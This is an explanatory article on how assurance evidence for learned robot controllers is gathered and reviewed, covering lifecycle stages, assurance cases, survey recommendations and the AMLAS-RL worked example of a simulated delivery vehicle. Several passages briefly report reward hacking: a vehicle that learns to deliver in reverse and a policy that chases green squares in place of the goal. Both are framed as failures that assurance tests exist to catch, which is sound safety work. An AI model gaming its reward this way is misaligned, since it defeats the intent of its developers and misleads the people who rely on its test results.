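# How assurance evidence for learned robot controllers is gathered and reviewed

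## Learned controllers, their lifecycle and the assurance case

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that chooses a robot's actions from its sensor readings. A training procedure fits its behaviour to examples or to the results of trial and error, so engineers do not write the rules line by line. In safety engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system meets its requirements, and the work that produces that confidence. For a learned controller, this work starts before training, when engineers decide where the robot will run and what harm it must avoid, and continues for as long as the robot is in service. Its main written product is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is fit for a stated use. Most public examples concern simulated vehicles, driverless cars and research robots, and their findings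 do not necessarily apply to other machines.

### How a robot comes to have a learned controller

Robots work in a loop, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides into seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors collect raw data. Software uses the data to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, then selects an action, which the motors carry out. The movement changes what the sensors pick up next. In the textbook's example of a drone, the object detection software handles about 30 camera frames a second, the path planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller runs about 200 times a second. A learned model can fill one of these roles, or nearly all of them if it is an "end-to-end" model, which maps sensor data directly to actions.

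Because of the loop, a controller's mistakes affect its later inputs. A wrong turn of the wheel changes everything the robot senses afterwards, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph.

The controller's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(u | x), which gives the probability of taking action u in state x. The state is the robot's situation as its sensors and software represent it. Many policies return just one action per state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that a good policy is hard to write by hand because the designer would have to work out which features of large amounts of sensor data matter, and then how each combination of them should drive the motors. Developers therefore train policies, mostly in one of two ways.

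In imitation learning, an expert, often a human operator, demonstrates the task. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, records pairs of states and expert actions, then adjusts the model's parameters until a chosen measure of the gap between its actions and the expert's is small. The known weakness is drift, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as small errors accumulating once the policy controls the robot, until it reaches states that the expert rarely or never visited. For example, demonstrations by a careful driver who never strays towards the kerb don't show how to steer away from it. A close match to the demonstrations is therefore only weak evidence of how the robot will behave when its own actions determine which states it reaches.

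Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The robot tries actions and receives a reward after each one, a number that signals how well it is doing, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The quantity to maximise is usually the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 10 that arrives after a delay of twenty steps weighs only about 1.2 in the decision taken now. Choices like this one shape how cautious the robot becomes, and they look nothing like safety requirements.

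Trial and error takes many episodes, and some end badly. Developers therefore usually train the policy in a simulator before trying it on the real robot, as *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) notes. This saves time and hardware, but the policy may behave differently on the physical robot, a problem known as the simulation-to-reality gap.

### Why the usual trace from requirement to code is missing

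Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, trained a controller for a small simulated delivery vehicle. The controller takes in 48 range readings (16 each for the goal, a set of unsafe zones and an obstacle) and outputs the speeds of the left and right wheels. The reward rises when the vehicle gets closer to its goal. It falls by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 if the vehicle hits the obstacle, which also ends the episode. One of the safety requirements limits collisions to one mission in ten. That limit is convenient for an illustration but far looser than anyone would accept for a car.

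Suppose first that engineers programmed such a vehicle by hand, with the requirement "stop when an obstacle is closer than 30 centimetres". A programmer would turn the requirement into a condition in the code, and a tester would put a box 29 centimetres away and check that the wheels stop. A reviewer could start from the requirement, the line of code or the test and find the other two. Software engineers call this traceability, which *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) defines as the ability to follow the life of a requirement both forwards and backwards. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires it. *RBT4DNN* (2025) points out that developers of critical systems such as aircraft and medical devices must trace their tests back to requirements.

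No particular group of numerical weights in the trained vehicle's network represents the collision limit. The nearest thing to it is the penalty of 10, which the developers chose to make collisions unattractive compared with progress towards the goal, not to set a collision rate of one in ten. Training under the same penalty could in principle produce a policy that collides in 2% of missions or in 20%, so someone has to run the vehicle and count the collisions. The lack of an explicit rule also makes repairs awkward. A developer who finds a bad manoeuvre near the obstacle has no line of code to correct, and retraining with a changed reward or training process may alter other manoeuvres that were fine before.

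EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the avionics company Daedalean wrote in a joint report quoted by Aviation Today (2021) that, unlike when compiling code, "the whole training process influences the output", from the data down to the specialised hardware. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites the same report for the view that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", and adds that repeatable tests fail because a network's output is non-deterministic by design. That addition goes too far, because a network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same input, and Imrie and colleagues used a type of policy that is deterministic once trained. The problem is that nobody can predict the output from the requirement.

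The type of sensor can make a requirement harder to specify. A distance threshold is easy to state for a range reading, but *RBT4DNN* observes that requirements on camera images are hard even to write formally because the input has so many dimensions. For example, no simple condition on pixels defines "pedestrian".

Engineers can still write requirements for a learned controller and test against them. But reviewers can't read its logic to check cases that no test covered, so the assurance case has to rely on the tests, the data and the record of how training went.

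### The lifecycle and the operating domain

The stages at which developers gather this evidence make up the lifecycle. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe four of them, from data management to deployment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, put two more in front, which gives this order:

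1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the robot, its surroundings and the learned component's role, and work out which of the system's safety requirements fall on that component.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate those requirements into terms that developers can train and test against. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a limit on how far a box drawn around a pedestrian may exceed the smallest box that would fit.
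3. **Data management.** Developers collect and prepare data, keeping the data for verification apart from the data for training. In reinforcement learning there may be no fixed data set, and a simulator plus a plan for using it takes its place.
4. **Learning.** They choose a type of model, train it and test candidates internally.
5. **Verification.** People who preferably had no part in the training check the finished model against its requirements, on situations it has not met before.
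6. **Deployment.** Engineers integrate the model with the rest of the robot, test the combination, and then monitor and update it in service.

After a failed verification check, the team may return to training, the data or the requirements, and data from operation can feed the next round of training. EASA draws its version of the lifecycle as a W instead of the V that engineers traditionally use for software development. The W has data management and training in the middle and includes a separate step for independent verification of the data and the learning.

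Data comes early in the sequence because, as Ashmore and colleagues put it, it encodes the requirements that developers want the model to embody. A situation missing from the data is therefore much like a missing requirement. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the simulated world encode the requirements. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to make every delivery in reverse. It could earn a high reward and still endanger the goods, depending on how it carries them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

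Everything in the list depends on the operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the makers intend the robot. Car makers call this the operational design domain. For the simulated delivery vehicle, it is an area with one obstacle, eight unsafe zones and a goal, all in random positions. A second obstacle, or a moving one, would put the vehicle outside this domain, and test results from inside it would give no direct support there. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists defining this domain as a key remaining challenge, along with keeping a trace from the domain of the whole system down to the neural network.

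### What an assurance case looks like

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and needs support. Evidence is the material developers offer to support it, such as test results, proofs, logs and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assurance case whose top claim is about safety is usually called a safety case. In the definition that Hawkins and colleagues adopt, the claim is only that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

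Three levels are enough to show the form, here with the delivery vehicle's figures:

- **Top claim:** the vehicle is acceptably safe for delivering goods in its operating domain.
- **Supporting claim:** it rarely collides, which here means in no more than one mission in ten.
- **Evidence:** in 500 simulated missions with random starting positions, 5.4% ended in a collision.

The argument connects these lines, and most of the disagreement tends to arise there. To get from the evidence to the supporting claim, a reader has to accept that 500 missions are enough, that random positions resemble those the vehicle will meet, and that the simulator behaves like the real thing. Imrie and colleagues had not yet tried a physical robot, so their figures support a claim about the simulated vehicle only. To get from the supporting claim to the top one, the reader has to accept that collisions are the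 hazard that matters, or that other claims cover the rest.

The verification team ran 250 further missions that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The collision rate rose to 7.6%, still within the limit. But the vehicle reached its goal in only 57.6% of these missions, against a required 60%, and spent an average of 23.5 time steps in unsafe zones, against a limit of 20. The results still supported the claim that the vehicle rarely collides, but not the broader claim that it meets its safety requirements throughout its operating domain, even though the averages over random starts had looked acceptable.

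Real cases contain many more claims. Engineers often draw a case as a diagram in a standard notation, and reviewers may record defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. According to *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026), regulations and standards assume much the same chain: identified hazards, requirements derived from them, defined metrics and traceable evidence.

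### A safe component is not a safe robot

Imrie and colleagues' scenario includes a collision limit for the delivery vehicle because people have to fetch a damaged vehicle, which puts them at risk. The owner could lower that risk by improving the recovery procedure without changing the network, and a better network would not help much if the recovery procedure were reckless.

Safety in this sense is a property of the robot, people, procedures and surroundings together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how engineers determine a learned component's share in safety by asking how the component could contribute to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues add that a conventional backup can reduce what engineers have to demonstrate about the learned component. Having a human who can take over may also reduce it, though engineers then have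 to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score, argues that claims about safe component performance are "merely technical artifice" without a context of use. It also objects to treating safety as a tolerable rate of harm. In its view, a safety claim should cover every foreseen state of the system and its environment, and observation can only falsify it. On that view, "at most one collision in ten" is a claim about risk, not safety. The objection is strong against an assurance case that stops at the component's failure rate, but weaker against one that uses the rate as a single step and then shows what happens to people and goods when the component fails. Since no finite set of tests can rule out every failure of a trained network, engineers will need such rates somewhere in the argument.

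### Who makes the case and who judges it

Developers build the controller and usually write most of the assurance case, while safety engineers supply the hazard analysis. Independent verifiers then test the controller. They may work for the same company as the developers, provided they did not train the model and the developers cannot tune it to the verifiers' tests. Imrie and colleagues propose a process in which the verification team writes its own plan and the developers have no access to it during development.

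Assessors from outside the project examine the argument and evidence, sometimes on behalf of a customer or an authority. Regulators set the rules and, in some industries, decide whether a product may enter service. In June 2026, for example, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulations contain common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, noted that the draft relied on a safety case instead of a single pass mark for performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies as the parties who will have to apply the rules in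 the same way.

Operators run the robots day to day, keep them inside the operating domain and step in when something goes wrong. They are often the first to find out that an assumption in the safety case was false. Their reports matter because the developer has to keep the case true for the rest of the system's working life after it is approved for deployment.

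## What surveys recommend as evidence at each lifecycle stage

Several surveys sort the hundreds of proposed methods for checking learned models by what they can contribute to an assurance case. Ashmore and colleagues give the fullest list for each stage of the lifecycle. They posted a first version in 2019 and published the final one in 2021, so it omits newer methods. For each stage they define "desiderata", properties that the data, the model or the test results should have before anyone relies on them in a safety argument. They define 14 in total and list 35 open problems that made these properties hard to achieve.

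Engineers can't treat the fourteen properties as a checklist with pass marks, because how much each one matters depends on the robot and its operating domain, and some of them conflict. For example, making a model simple enough for people to understand is likely to make it less accurate.

### Data management

Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Data is relevant if it fits the behaviour developers want in the operating domain, so German road signs would not be relevant to a car for British roads. It is complete if it has a suitable spread and mix of features across the inputs the model may receive. Balance concerns the data set alone, and for a classifier it mostly means having enough examples of each class. Sensor errors, bugs in the recording software and wrong labels all make data less accurate. Even careful people can disagree about a label, such as whether someone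 walking along astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

Completeness is hard to pin down. Ashmore and colleagues start from *I*, the set of all inputs that the software can accept, and mark out three overlapping parts of it:

- *O*, the inputs to expect in the operating domain
- *F*, the inputs that may arrive when another part of the system has failed
- *A*, the inputs that an attacker might produce

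A fly on the camera lens belongs in *O*, and a cracked lens belongs in *F*. Starting the simulated delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained from random positions produces plenty of inputs from *O*, but never the readings of a jammed range sensor. Those readings belong in *F*, so someone has to add them deliberately.

The data team should therefore give assessors the collection plan along with the data, including reasons for the conditions it covers, and plots of how often each feature takes each value. An analysis of large empty regions in the data is also useful, because the model has no nearby training data for an input from the middle of one. Records of where the data came from and who changed it help rule out tampering and accidents. If a simulator produced the data, the team needs evidence that the simulator works properly and resembles the real world.

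*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) reports that safety-critical systems need a more deliberate data split than the random fifth developers often set aside for testing. Both parts should contain enough rare cases and closely resemble what the system will meet in operation.

Eleven of the 35 open problems concern data. In 2021 there was no settled way to measure how completely a data set covers an operating domain, to show that synthetic data reflects the real world rather than the quirks of one simulator, or to verify a complex simulation. For a controller trained in simulation, the problems with simulators probably matter more than all the advice about labels, because the simulator generates every situation the policy learns from. These problems had not gone away by 2026, when *Engineering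 Reliable Autonomous Systems* compared several robot projects. It credits one, on grasping space debris, with formal requirements, proofs and fault injection results, but still lists the transfer from simulation to hardware as an open problem.

### Model learning

The trained model should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable. A performant model does well on numerical measures once it is part of a system. A robust model keeps doing well when inputs differ from the training data, for instance on a flooded road or after a sensor failure. A reusable model can serve, whole or in part, in a system it was not originally intended for. An interpretable model produces material that helps people analyse its outputs.

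Besides the model, Ashmore and colleagues expect this stage to produce a "performance deficit report", which describes where the model falls short and therefore what further data to collect. They also want the assurance case to justify the choice of performance measures and training methods. The justification matters because a single score is easy to produce, and developers often report one without explaining its relevance to the operating domain. The evidence should also include a record of the hyperparameters, which are settings of the training procedure, such as the discount factor in reinforcement learning. Nobody fully understood how these settings affect a model's performance.

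A team that starts from an existing network may be able to reuse some of the evidence about it, provided that the assumptions behind the evidence still hold. The team may also inherit the network's faults, and ensuring that an existing model is free of faults was an open problem in 2021. Explaining a complex model's overall behaviour in a way that people can use was also an open problem. Methods existed for explaining single decisions, but there was no systematic way to build an explanation of the whole model from them.

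A policy trained by reinforcement learning can score well in tests without having learned what the programmer believes it has learned. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives the example of a policy that appears to head for the goal square on a grid but has really learned to head for a green square. The policy will do perfectly in every test where the goal is green, so a test has to separate the two explanations, for example by moving the colour away from the goal. The paper recommends explicit tests for known weaknesses of this kind, including reward hacking. It also points to statistical measures of how variable and how risky a reinforcement learning method is, both during training and afterwards.

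### Model verification

At this stage the desiderata apply to the verification results. Comprehensive results cover all the requirements and operating conditions, as well as the properties that earlier stages were supposed to deliver. Contextually relevant results concern things that matter for the robot's operation. For a car, tolerance of changing weather is more relevant than tolerance of changing image contrast. Comprehensible results state their assumptions and limits, and describe failures well enough for someone to fix the cause.

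The evidence includes test results, any proofs, measures of test coverage, and a list of failures. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that an independent review of the requirements may be even more important for learned models than for ordinary software, because no formal chain leads from the requirements to the model. They also suggest listing every failed case in a table, with columns for features such as car model, surroundings and brightness. Developers may then see a pattern, such as the model missing white cars driving away on forest roads, and know what data to collect next.

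How realistic a simulator has to be depends on the test. A simulator that generates everyday traffic to check normal behaviour must resemble real traffic, while one that feeds the model random inputs to provoke a failure only has to work as its programmers intended.

Advice on test coverage has changed the most since 2021. Software testers often measure what share of the code their tests run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because the same few lines of code run whatever the input. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that the tests activate. Ashmore and colleagues included such measures in their list of methods, but warned that nobody had shown the value of reaching a given level of coverage. Two years later, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues called the value of such measures questionable, and Ellis and colleagues cited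 research that found neuron coverage insufficient.

The newest account, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), is a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. It cites evidence that raising neuron coverage does not necessarily help testers find more faults. A high neuron coverage figure in an assurance case therefore deserves little weight today. Zheng and colleagues would rather count which objects, relations, events and hazardous interactions the tests have included.

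One of the eight open problems listed under verification applies directly to learned controllers. When the states in a model of the robot's world come from data, it is hard to say what each state represents, and therefore hard to write a meaningful property to check. Experts can sometimes define the states themselves, giving each a plain meaning such as "at a junction with a pedestrian ahead". Tools can then calculate the probability that a policy breaks a requirement.

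### Model deployment

A deployed model should be fit for purpose, tolerable and adaptable. Fitness for purpose depends on the system the model is used in, so the same model may suit one robot but not another. A model is tolerable if the rest of the system can cope with its occasional errors, and adaptable if engineers can readily change it during its service life.

Tolerability is a requirement on the robot as a whole. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues report that standards for the most critical systems set a target of around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 114,000 years, whereas developers of ordinary AI regard 99% accuracy as excellent. These figures measure different things, since most wrong outputs are harmless. But a classifier that handles ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 mistakes an hour, and something else in the system has to stop them from doing damage.

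Ashmore and colleagues recommend testing the model on the computer that will run it in service, because a change in how the hardware represents numbers can affect accuracy. They also list the model's maximum allowed response time, the equipment that must be working for safe use, and a way to detect and replace bad outputs. Logs should record at least the model's inputs, so that investigators can explain its behaviour after an accident. They suggest putting the machine in a safe state before updating it. A driverless car, for example, might be parked and empty, with the brake on and the doors locked.

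Ashmore and colleagues listed six open problems for this stage, including how to notice early enough that inputs have drifted away from the training data, what to log and for how long, and how to manage a fleet in which different vehicles run different versions. Only two of the methods they tabulated for this stage supported updating. They thought this might be because few manufacturers, if any, then had large numbers of such systems in use.

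The table sets the recommended evidence for each stage beside its limits.

| Stage | Recommended evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collection plan, coverage analysis, data history, checks on the simulator | Which situations the developers included and which they left out | That they thought of every situation that matters, or that the policy handles the ones they included |
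| Model learning | Reasons for the choice of model and measures, training settings, internal test results, origin of reused parts | How the developers arrived at this model and where they found it weak | Independent proof of performance, since the developers tuned the model using these same tests |
| Verification by testing | Independent results on new situations, with the circumstances of each failure | How the model behaves in the tested situations and, with suitable sampling, roughly how often it fails | That no failures exist elsewhere, or that the simulator is right |
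| Verification by proof | Proved properties with their assumptions, counterexamples | That a stated property holds for every input in a stated set | That the property captures what safety requires, or that its assumptions hold on the physical robot |
| Deployment | Tests on the robot's own computer, tests of the fallback, operating logs, update records | That the model works with the rest of this robot in the conditions met so far | Safety in new conditions or after a change |

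### How the surveys chose their material

Most of these surveys rely on their authors' judgement about what to include. Ashmore and colleagues drew on the research literature and on more than 15 projects in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, so their lifecycle is based partly on practice. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cover "selected key research contributions" and group them by whether engineers use the AI inside the product, inside a product that keeps learning in service, or as a tool during development.

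Ellis and colleagues describe their work as a preliminary attempt to place recent methods for autonomous vehicles on the V-model of systems engineering. They use three phases: development, acquisition (testing and evaluating a system before taking it on) and sustainment. They conclude that most research has gone into development, but they base this on the number of references in each section of their paper, which may reflect what they read as much as the field itself. The agenda by Zheng and colleagues grew out of discussions at Shonan Seminar No. 235, a research meeting.

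For *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) systematically searched for work from 1985 to 2021 using the terms assurance, validation, verification and testing. The search covered nine branches of AI, including reinforcement learning and expert systems, and included journals, conferences, books, dissertations and industry white papers. They found more than 200 relevant works that described methods. Up to the early 1990s, this literature was mostly about expert systems, whose rules people can read. Work on checking systems that learn from data grew quickly only after 2000.

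They define assurance much more broadly than safety engineers do, as a process applied at every stage of the lifecycle that ensures a system's outcomes are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair. The definition omits safety, although they discuss it elsewhere. Ashmore and colleagues use the word only for evidence that supports a safety argument, so a method can count as good assurance in one survey and be almost irrelevant in the other.

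Batarseh and colleagues compared methods by giving each paper one point or none on ten questions and totalling the points. The questions included whether the method was specific to AI, whether the paper supplied a large data set, and whether anyone had applied the method to a real problem. Two points depend on a paper's authors declaring their own success. Another goes to methods without obvious limitations, which may penalise authors who are open about theirs. Although the total is a fair guide to which papers are useful to read, it is a poor measure of how strong their evidence is for a robot. For example, a 2020 paper on how ordinary people understand explanations of reinforcement learning scored nine out of ten.

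All these surveys agree that evidence has to come from the whole lifecycle, that the data needs its own checks, and that a good test score is not enough. However, they did not reach these conclusions independently. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues adopted a simplified version of Ashmore and colleagues' lifecycle, and Ellis and colleagues wrote their mapping to accompany earlier reviews, including Batarseh and colleagues'.

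### From judging the model to judging the robot

The surveys disagree mainly about what the evidence should cover. Ashmore and colleagues follow the model into deployment but leave the assurance of the complete system outside their survey. Ellis and colleagues treat the model and the complete system as separate subjects for evaluation. For a learned component, they recommend measures such as robustness to a changed environment and the ability to fail gracefully. For a whole vehicle, the outcome of a set mission may be more informative. A plain accuracy score counts all errors equally, but they note that a car's failure to see a pedestrian, which may kill someone, is more serious than an unnecessary stop, which is a nuisance.

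An autonomous system is still hard to specify when it is assessed as a whole. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues (2019) describe a "semantic gap", which opens when nobody can write a complete specification of what the system should do. Better testing cannot close this gap, because tests only check behaviour against requirements that someone has thought of. They also identify a responsibility gap, where the usual conditions for holding a person morally responsible for harm are absent, and evidence about a model's performance does not address it. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still find gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI systems and that of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose extending conventional methods within a single framework, and expect this to reduce the gaps only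 partly.

Zheng and colleagues make the most explicit case for moving from assuring individual models to assuring whole systems. They argue that information can be lost at each step as a robot turns a camera image into a list of objects, the list into a plan, and the plan into movement. If the perception software leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner may work correctly and still drive the robot into the pedestrian. This can happen even when a proof about the planner holds and the perception model has a high accuracy score.

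They therefore want engineers to attach a contract to each component. The contract states what the component assumes, such as a certain quality of sensor data, and what it should deliver, including how uncertain it is. Reviewers can then check whether one component delivers what the next one assumes. Tests and the monitors that watch the robot in operation target the same contracts.

This is a research plan, and nobody has yet shown all of it working on a real product. It also suits some robots better than others. Zheng and colleagues intend their large AI models to assist with perception and planning, not to control the machine directly. Ellis and colleagues concentrate on vehicles built from separate modules, because people can see what each module is for. An end-to-end controller produces no intermediate list of objects that engineers can inspect. They can still write a contract for its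 inputs and outputs, but they lose most of the checks in between.

The University of York's 2021 AMLAS guidance covered the learned component, while its later *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) addresses the whole system. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes remain valid but need extra methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

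*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which uses inspection robots as its example, observes that traditional approaches often keep evidence from development separate from evidence gathered in operation. The resulting assurance arguments are fragmented and hard to maintain as the robot changes.

### Testing or proof

No survey recommends relying on tests alone or proofs alone, but the surveys differ in how much they expect from proof. Ashmore and colleagues call proof "irrefutable evidence" that a model has a formally stated property, but they found far fewer methods for proof than for testing. Most of the proof methods worked only on neural networks. They typically proved that a network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a chosen one, but it is often unclear what that distance means on the road.

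Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues use three classes from the standard ISO 5469 to sort AI technology by whether it can meet existing safety standards. Class I technology can meet them directly, for example through a proof that every combination of input and output is safe. Class II technology cannot, but an added safeguard makes up for this. A well-known safeguard is the "safety bag", a conventionally built checker that blocks unsafe results, which railway engineers used in the 1980s for a signalling system at the highest integrity level. For Class III technology, no available safeguard is sufficient.

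The same survey expresses doubt that proof in advance can work in general for robots in open environments, because nobody can write down all the rules and there are too many possible situations. One of its examples of a successful proof involved a network of only 300 nodes. It also reports a general view that field testing alone cannot provide enough evidence. Most developers of driverless cars and collaborative robots therefore rely heavily on simulation, but they still face the unsolved problem of showing that a simulator is right.

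Zheng and colleagues accept that proving a large general-purpose model correct is not yet feasible, and suggest proofs for smaller targets, such as the contracts between components, the software that translates one representation into another, and small control networks. Researchers have already proved safety properties of an emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning, combined with a mathematical model of the vehicle. Zheng and colleagues also warn against merging proofs, test statistics, simulation results and field records into a single confidence score, since each depends on different assumptions. This seems right, because a reviewer who sees only the combined score cannot tell which part to distrust when an assumption fails.

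### Advice written for image classifiers

Ashmore and colleagues meant their survey to cover reinforcement learning too, but many of the methods in it come from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into named categories. Some of this advice must be adapted for controllers, and some isn't useful for them.

Data balance, for example, is easy to check for an image classifier by counting the pictures in each class, but a controller that outputs wheel speeds has no classes to count. For the controller, the concern is that the data contains hours of open floor and only a few seconds of near-collisions. The survey's broader idea of feature imbalance, where some conditions are much rarer in the data than others, still applies.

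The usual scores for classifiers work only when each output is either right or wrong, but in most states a robot has several acceptable actions. Swerving left may be as good as swerving right. Batarseh and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has no predefined outcome, which makes it hard to know what to validate. This applies to single actions, but whole missions have countable outcomes, such as collisions and completed deliveries, so evidence about a controller should come mainly from complete runs. A held-out set of recorded driving cannot replace these runs, because the new policy may reach situations that are not in the recordings.

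Developers often enlarge an image data set by altering the pictures. Mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, but mirroring a frame from a driving demonstration reverses the correct steering direction. Many proof methods also assume that similar inputs should produce similar outputs, but when an obstacle is dead ahead, a shift of a few centimetres can change the best action from passing on the left to passing on the right.

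Fallbacks need the same care. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that when a system detects an invalid output, it could use the last good one instead. This can work for a camera labelling a parked car, since the label from a moment ago is probably still correct, but a vehicle that keeps repeating its last steering command will leave the road at the next bend.

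## A six-stage process worked through on one controller

AMLAS, the University of York's process for assuring machine-learned components, focuses mainly on classifiers, as the surveys do. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and suggested only that it might also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In 2025 Imrie and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement-learning controllers as AMLAS-RL. Their worked example is the simulated delivery vehicle. They publish its requirements, reward, test plans and results, so a reader can follow one controller through the stages and examine the evidence as an assessor would.

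The process runs alongside development and produces a safety case for the learned component. At the end of each stage, the team fits its evidence into a ready-made argument pattern, and the filled-in patterns together form the case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an AMLAS safety case for part of a car's emergency braking system, puts the number of documents the process produces at 34. AMLAS assumes that someone has already analysed the whole system's hazards correctly. If that analysis is wrong, the component can meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

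The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* mentions users from healthcare to transport but gives no figures. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, still lists reinforcement learning as a future extension. It does describe one earlier attempt, in which Festor and colleagues applied the original process to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. The hard part came at the start, when clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. The delivery vehicle is easier because its hazards fit into three short requirements.

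The table gives the main inputs and outputs of AMLAS-RL. The last column lists typical reasons for repeating a stage.

| Stage | What goes in | What the team does | What comes out | What brings the team back here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the robot, its surroundings and the learned component | Decides which safety requirements fall on the component | Safety requirements for the component | A newly found hazard, or an operating domain too broad to make safe |
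| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements from stage 1 | Puts them into terms that developers can train and test for | Requirements for the trained model | Requirements too vague to guide the reward |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the trained model | Sets out which situations training must cover, and plans the training and tests | Data requirements with reasons; training, internal test and verification plans | Failures that point to a gap in training or testing |
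| 4. Learning | Model requirements; training and internal test plans | Designs the reward, trains candidates and picks the best | Trained model, development log, internal test results | Integration tests that reveal a bad manoeuvre |
| 5. Verification | Model, its requirements and the verification plan | Independent engineers test and analyse the model | Verification results and log | Any retrained model |
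| 6. Deployment | Model, system requirements and descriptions, operational scenarios | Integrates the model and tests the whole robot | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour | Any update to the deployed model |

### From a delivery job to three requirements

The vehicle starts each mission with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whether or not it moves, so it has 250 steps to reach its goal. The team decided that the vehicle should succeed in at least 60% of missions. They also carried out a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which engineers work through a design and ask how each part could deviate from what they intended. They found that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones during a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. Imrie and colleagues don't specify what makes the zones unsafe, but mention radiation and magnetism as possibilities.

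Scoping produced three safety requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches the goal with energy to spare, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: the vehicle is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
- SR3: the vehicle collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1 per mission.

In stage 2, a team normally has to translate requirements for the whole system into requirements for the learned component. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must spot stop signs. The car's designers need the software to detect a sign correctly in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres. The developers turn this and two related requirements into a minimum of 0.90 on a standard score for object detectors, and require the same score across listed levels of rain, fog and glare.

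The delivery vehicle's requirements apply to the network without translation, because the network has complete control of the vehicle. If the network only steered and another component set the speed, only some of the requirements would carry over. The team marked SR2 and SR3 as conflicting with reaching the goal, because the shortest route may run through an unsafe zone or close to the obstacle, so the developers knew to expect a trade-off. They chose to handle it with penalties in the reward rather than a constrained method, which counts violations separately and keeps their expected total below a set limit.

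An assessor could already object that none of the three safety requirements addresses robustness, which AMLAS requires in addition to performance. They don't specify what the vehicle should do when a range reading is noisy or missing, so the later tests don't cover this.

### Plans in place of datasets

For a classifier, stage 3 of AMLAS produces three datasets. Developers train on the first and test candidate models on the second. The verification team keeps the third to itself until the developers consider the model ready for release.

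In trial-and-error learning, the team can't collect the training states in advance, because the states the vehicle meets depend on its own actions, and those actions change during training. But the team can decide in advance how situations will arise and what to record, by choosing the simulator, the rule for placing objects, the conditions for ending an episode and the measurements to keep. AMLAS-RL therefore replaces each dataset with a plan that specifies these choices.

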